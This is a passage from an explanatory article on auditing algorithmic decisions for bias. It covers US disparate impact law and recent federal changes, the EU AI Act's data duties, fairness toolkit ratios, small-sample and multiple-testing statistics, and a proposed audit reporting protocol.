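The city took its formula from the Uniform Guidelines, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This 80 per cent rule has always been only a rough guide to when a disparity deserves attention.

A disparate impact case under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, requires more than a disparity. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps. Workers first show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

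An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step. The second and third steps are similar to the questions about cause. An employer whose scores predict job performance equally well in every group has some evidence of a business purpose. A benchmark model that predicts at least as well with a smaller disparity is evidence of a better alternative.

Federal agencies are now retreating from this doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional (Appel, *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*, 2026). According to Knappenberger, the office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. It would also require workers to prove that the practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity, and that an alternative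 would serve the employer equally well.

On that reading, an employer might defeat a claim by showing that the gap disappears after controlling for applicants' covariates. Accepting that defense would be a mistake if the tool misuses those covariates, as the lender's faulty model misuses postcode. The office's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

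The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination (disparate impact) in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases.

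Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York wrote disparate impact claims into its human rights law, as Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) explains. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's formula would also remain in effect after a federal withdrawal, because the city wrote it into its own rule.

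### The EU's duties on data

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, to take measures against any they find, and to use data that adequately represent the people concerned. Developers must also tell users, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.

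The Act specifies no metric or acceptable gap, so a developer could meet these duties with calibration curves and a benchmark model, or with much less. Its focus on data helps more with errors that come from small samples or bad labels than with gaps that come from covariate shift.

Checking for bias by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data, which European law restricts. Article 10(5) lets developers of high-risk systems use such data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and keep other parties from accessing them. The last condition makes it hard for even a willing developer to share the data with an outside auditor under this provision.

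The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest and allowing wider use of sensitive data for bias checks. The duties may already apply to developers, depending on whether the delay became law.

### Toolkits and the 80 per cent rule

Many developers compare groups with free software, and the packages define their ratios differently. Fairlearn divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so its ratios never exceed 1. Its equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the ratios for the false positive rate and the share of positive cases caught. AI Fairness 360 divides the rate of a group the user labels unprivileged by that of a privileged one, and its "disparate impact" figure is this ratio for favourable decisions. Aequitas divides each group's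 rate by that of a reference group. By default, it counts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of error rates.

Here are the results for the lender, with A as the privileged or reference group.

| | Correct scores, different risks | Wrong scores, same risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360: disparate impact, no call as favourable | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Fairlearn: equalized odds ratio | 0.138 | 0.125 |
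| Aequitas: FPR of B ÷ FPR of A | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Aequitas: FNR of B ÷ FNR of A | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Both models fail every test by a wide margin, and a user can't tell from the table which one needs repair. No single threshold would make the correct scores pass, because at least one error-rate ratio must reach Camp's floor of 2.09 or 1.44, both outside the range that Aequitas accepts. To pass, the lender would have to make its scores worse or treat people with equal risk differently.

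The 80 per cent rule also gives arbitrary results when error rates are low, because the result depends on whether the auditor compares errors or correct decisions. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of repayers in one group and 2 per cent in another. The ratio is 0.50, which fails the rule. But the classifier correctly leaves alone 99 and 98 per cent of repayers, and the ratio of those figures is 0.99, which passes. The federal agencies chose four fifths for selection rates in employment, and the Uniform Guidelines make allowance for small numbers and statistical significance. Nobody has shown that the same fraction separates acceptable from unacceptable error rates, and Fairlearn's user guide warns that people often misapply the rule. The toolkits are convenient for calculating rates, but users should ignore their pass marks.

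### Small groups

An impact ratio can mean little when the groups are small, as an example in New York's rule shows. A tool scores candidates for "culture fit", and three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, compared with two of four women in the same group. The impact ratios are 1.00 for the men and 0.67 for the women, although the counts differ by only one person. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the men's rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

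An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but this doesn't solve the problem of unreliable rates for small groups. The four men in the example are 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants, so the auditor must include them. In a dataset of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000 people, whose rate would be known very precisely. The auditor would still have to publish the group's numbers and give a reason for leaving it out. A limit on the width of the confidence interval would work better.

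Comparing every group with the most selected one also distorts impact ratios, because the highest of many noisy rates is partly due to chance. Suppose 14 groups of 12 applicants each have the same 50 per cent chance of selection. The highest group's rate will be about 74 per cent on average, and a typical group's impact ratio will be about two thirds. Most groups would then fall below four fifths even though all applicants had the same chance.

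Ratios of error rates are especially unstable. For the lender with 1,000 borrowers in each group, the gap in false positive rates is 23.9 points (95 per cent interval about 20 to 28), and the ratio is 7.2 (95 per cent interval about 5 to 10.5). With 100 borrowers in each group and the same rates, the intervals would be 11 to 37 points for the gap and 2 to 24 for the ratio.

### Many groups at once

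An auditor who tests 50 groups at the usual 5 per cent level will raise 2.5 false alarms on average if no group has a real disparity. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Testing only race and sex produces fewer false alarms but can miss a serious problem among, say, young women from one ethnic group.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer two ways to test many groups, which suit different purposes. To certify that a model performs adequately, an auditor needs limits on every group's disparity that are all correct at once. The procedure is:

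1. Calculate each group's disparity, meaning its error rate minus a target such as the average for everyone.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and calculate the disparities again.
3. Find the largest change in any group's disparity, after scaling the changes to allow for group size.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the value that 95 per cent of these largest changes stay below to set a limit for every group.

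Because the limits allow for the worst change in any group, they all hold at once with 95 per cent confidence in large samples. Without the scaling, the smallest groups, which have the noisiest rates, would make the limits too wide to be useful for the other groups.

An auditor who is flagging groups for a closer look can accept some mistakes. Cherian and Candès test whether each group's disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 50 groups and a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the smallest p-value has a limit of 0.002 and the tenth smallest a limit of 0.02. The auditor flags the last group in this order whose p-value is within its limit, along with every group before it. On average, at most about a tenth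 of the flags will be false.

They applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone had not shown.

They also certified, with 90 per cent confidence, that Black defendants rated high risk were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that rating. The groups they flagged for an unusually low PPV were women, women under 25 and white women under 25. This agrees with the earlier finding that COMPAS overstated women's risk. (The surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's data makes these PPV results less secure.)

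These flags show where a gap is without showing its cause. The gap may exist just because younger defendants are rearrested more often. But the method works for almost any measure. To find out whether the scores are wrong, an auditor would do better to apply it to calibration, treating every combination of group and score as a separate group.

An audit still needs enough data. In one simulation, limits meant to all hold at once 90 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time with 100 records and 88 per cent with 1,600. The auditor could certify only 15 per cent of the groups that deserved it with 100 records, compared with 74 per cent with 1,600. If an auditor cannot certify a small group, that is therefore not evidence that the model treats the group badly.

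### A reporting protocol

An audit that is meant to find a cause should report at least the following.

1. The number of people, flags and outcomes in each group, with confidence intervals for each gap as both a difference and a ratio. Readers can then recalculate any rate, and are less likely to mistake chance for a disparity or to rely on whichever figure the company prefers.
2. Every group examined, including those without a gap, and how the auditor allowed for their number. Otherwise, one chance result out of 50 can look like a discovery.
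3. The distribution of scores and the outcome rate at each score, by group. Pooled calibration hid the lender's errors about B, and error rates at one threshold can't show what would happen at another.
4. Error rates before and after control for covariates, with a list of the covariates and a reason for including each. The comparison prevents the auditor from blaming the model for differences between the groups' files. The list exposes an auditor who has controlled for the very input that the model misuses.
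5. The accuracy and error rates of a benchmark model in each group, for the same people. Without them, the bank that scored by postcode would pass as well as a lender that used the whole file.
6. Who recorded the outcomes, whose outcomes are missing, and what an independent check of a random sample found. If staff record repayers as defaulters, every later test will treat their mistakes as the borrowers' risk.
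7. The share of each group with similar members in the other, and the largest weight given to anyone. This prevents a handful of unusual people from deciding the result, and prevents claims about people who have no counterparts.
8. The assumptions behind any causal claim. To attribute a gap to covariate shift, for example, the auditor assumes that there is no outcome shift and that the outcome records are accurate. Listing these assumptions stops readers from taking a test that found no fault as proof that there is none.

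Outside auditors can rarely produce the whole list. Barocas, Guo and colleagues note that such auditors can usually only observe a system's outputs for given inputs, and that some systems have no public outputs at all.

| Access | Items an outside auditor can produce |
|---|---|
| Totals by group, including outcomes | 1, and 2 for the groups in the totals |
| Totals by group, score and outcome | Also 3 |
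| Individual scores, outcomes and files | Also 4, 5 and 7 |
| A new check of a sample of outcomes | Also the check in 6 |

Anyone can state the assumptions in item 8, but testing them mostly requires individual records. Analyzing combinations of groups also requires individual records, or totals already broken down by combination, and the Swedish reporters had neither.

The second row is a useful compromise where privacy law prevents the release of individual records. A lender with ten score bands and two groups could publish 40 numbers, and anyone could then check calibration and recalculate the error rates at every threshold between bands. For the remaining items, the lender could run the auditor's code and return the results, as Amsterdam did. An auditor who gets neither should report the size of the gap without attributing it to a cause.
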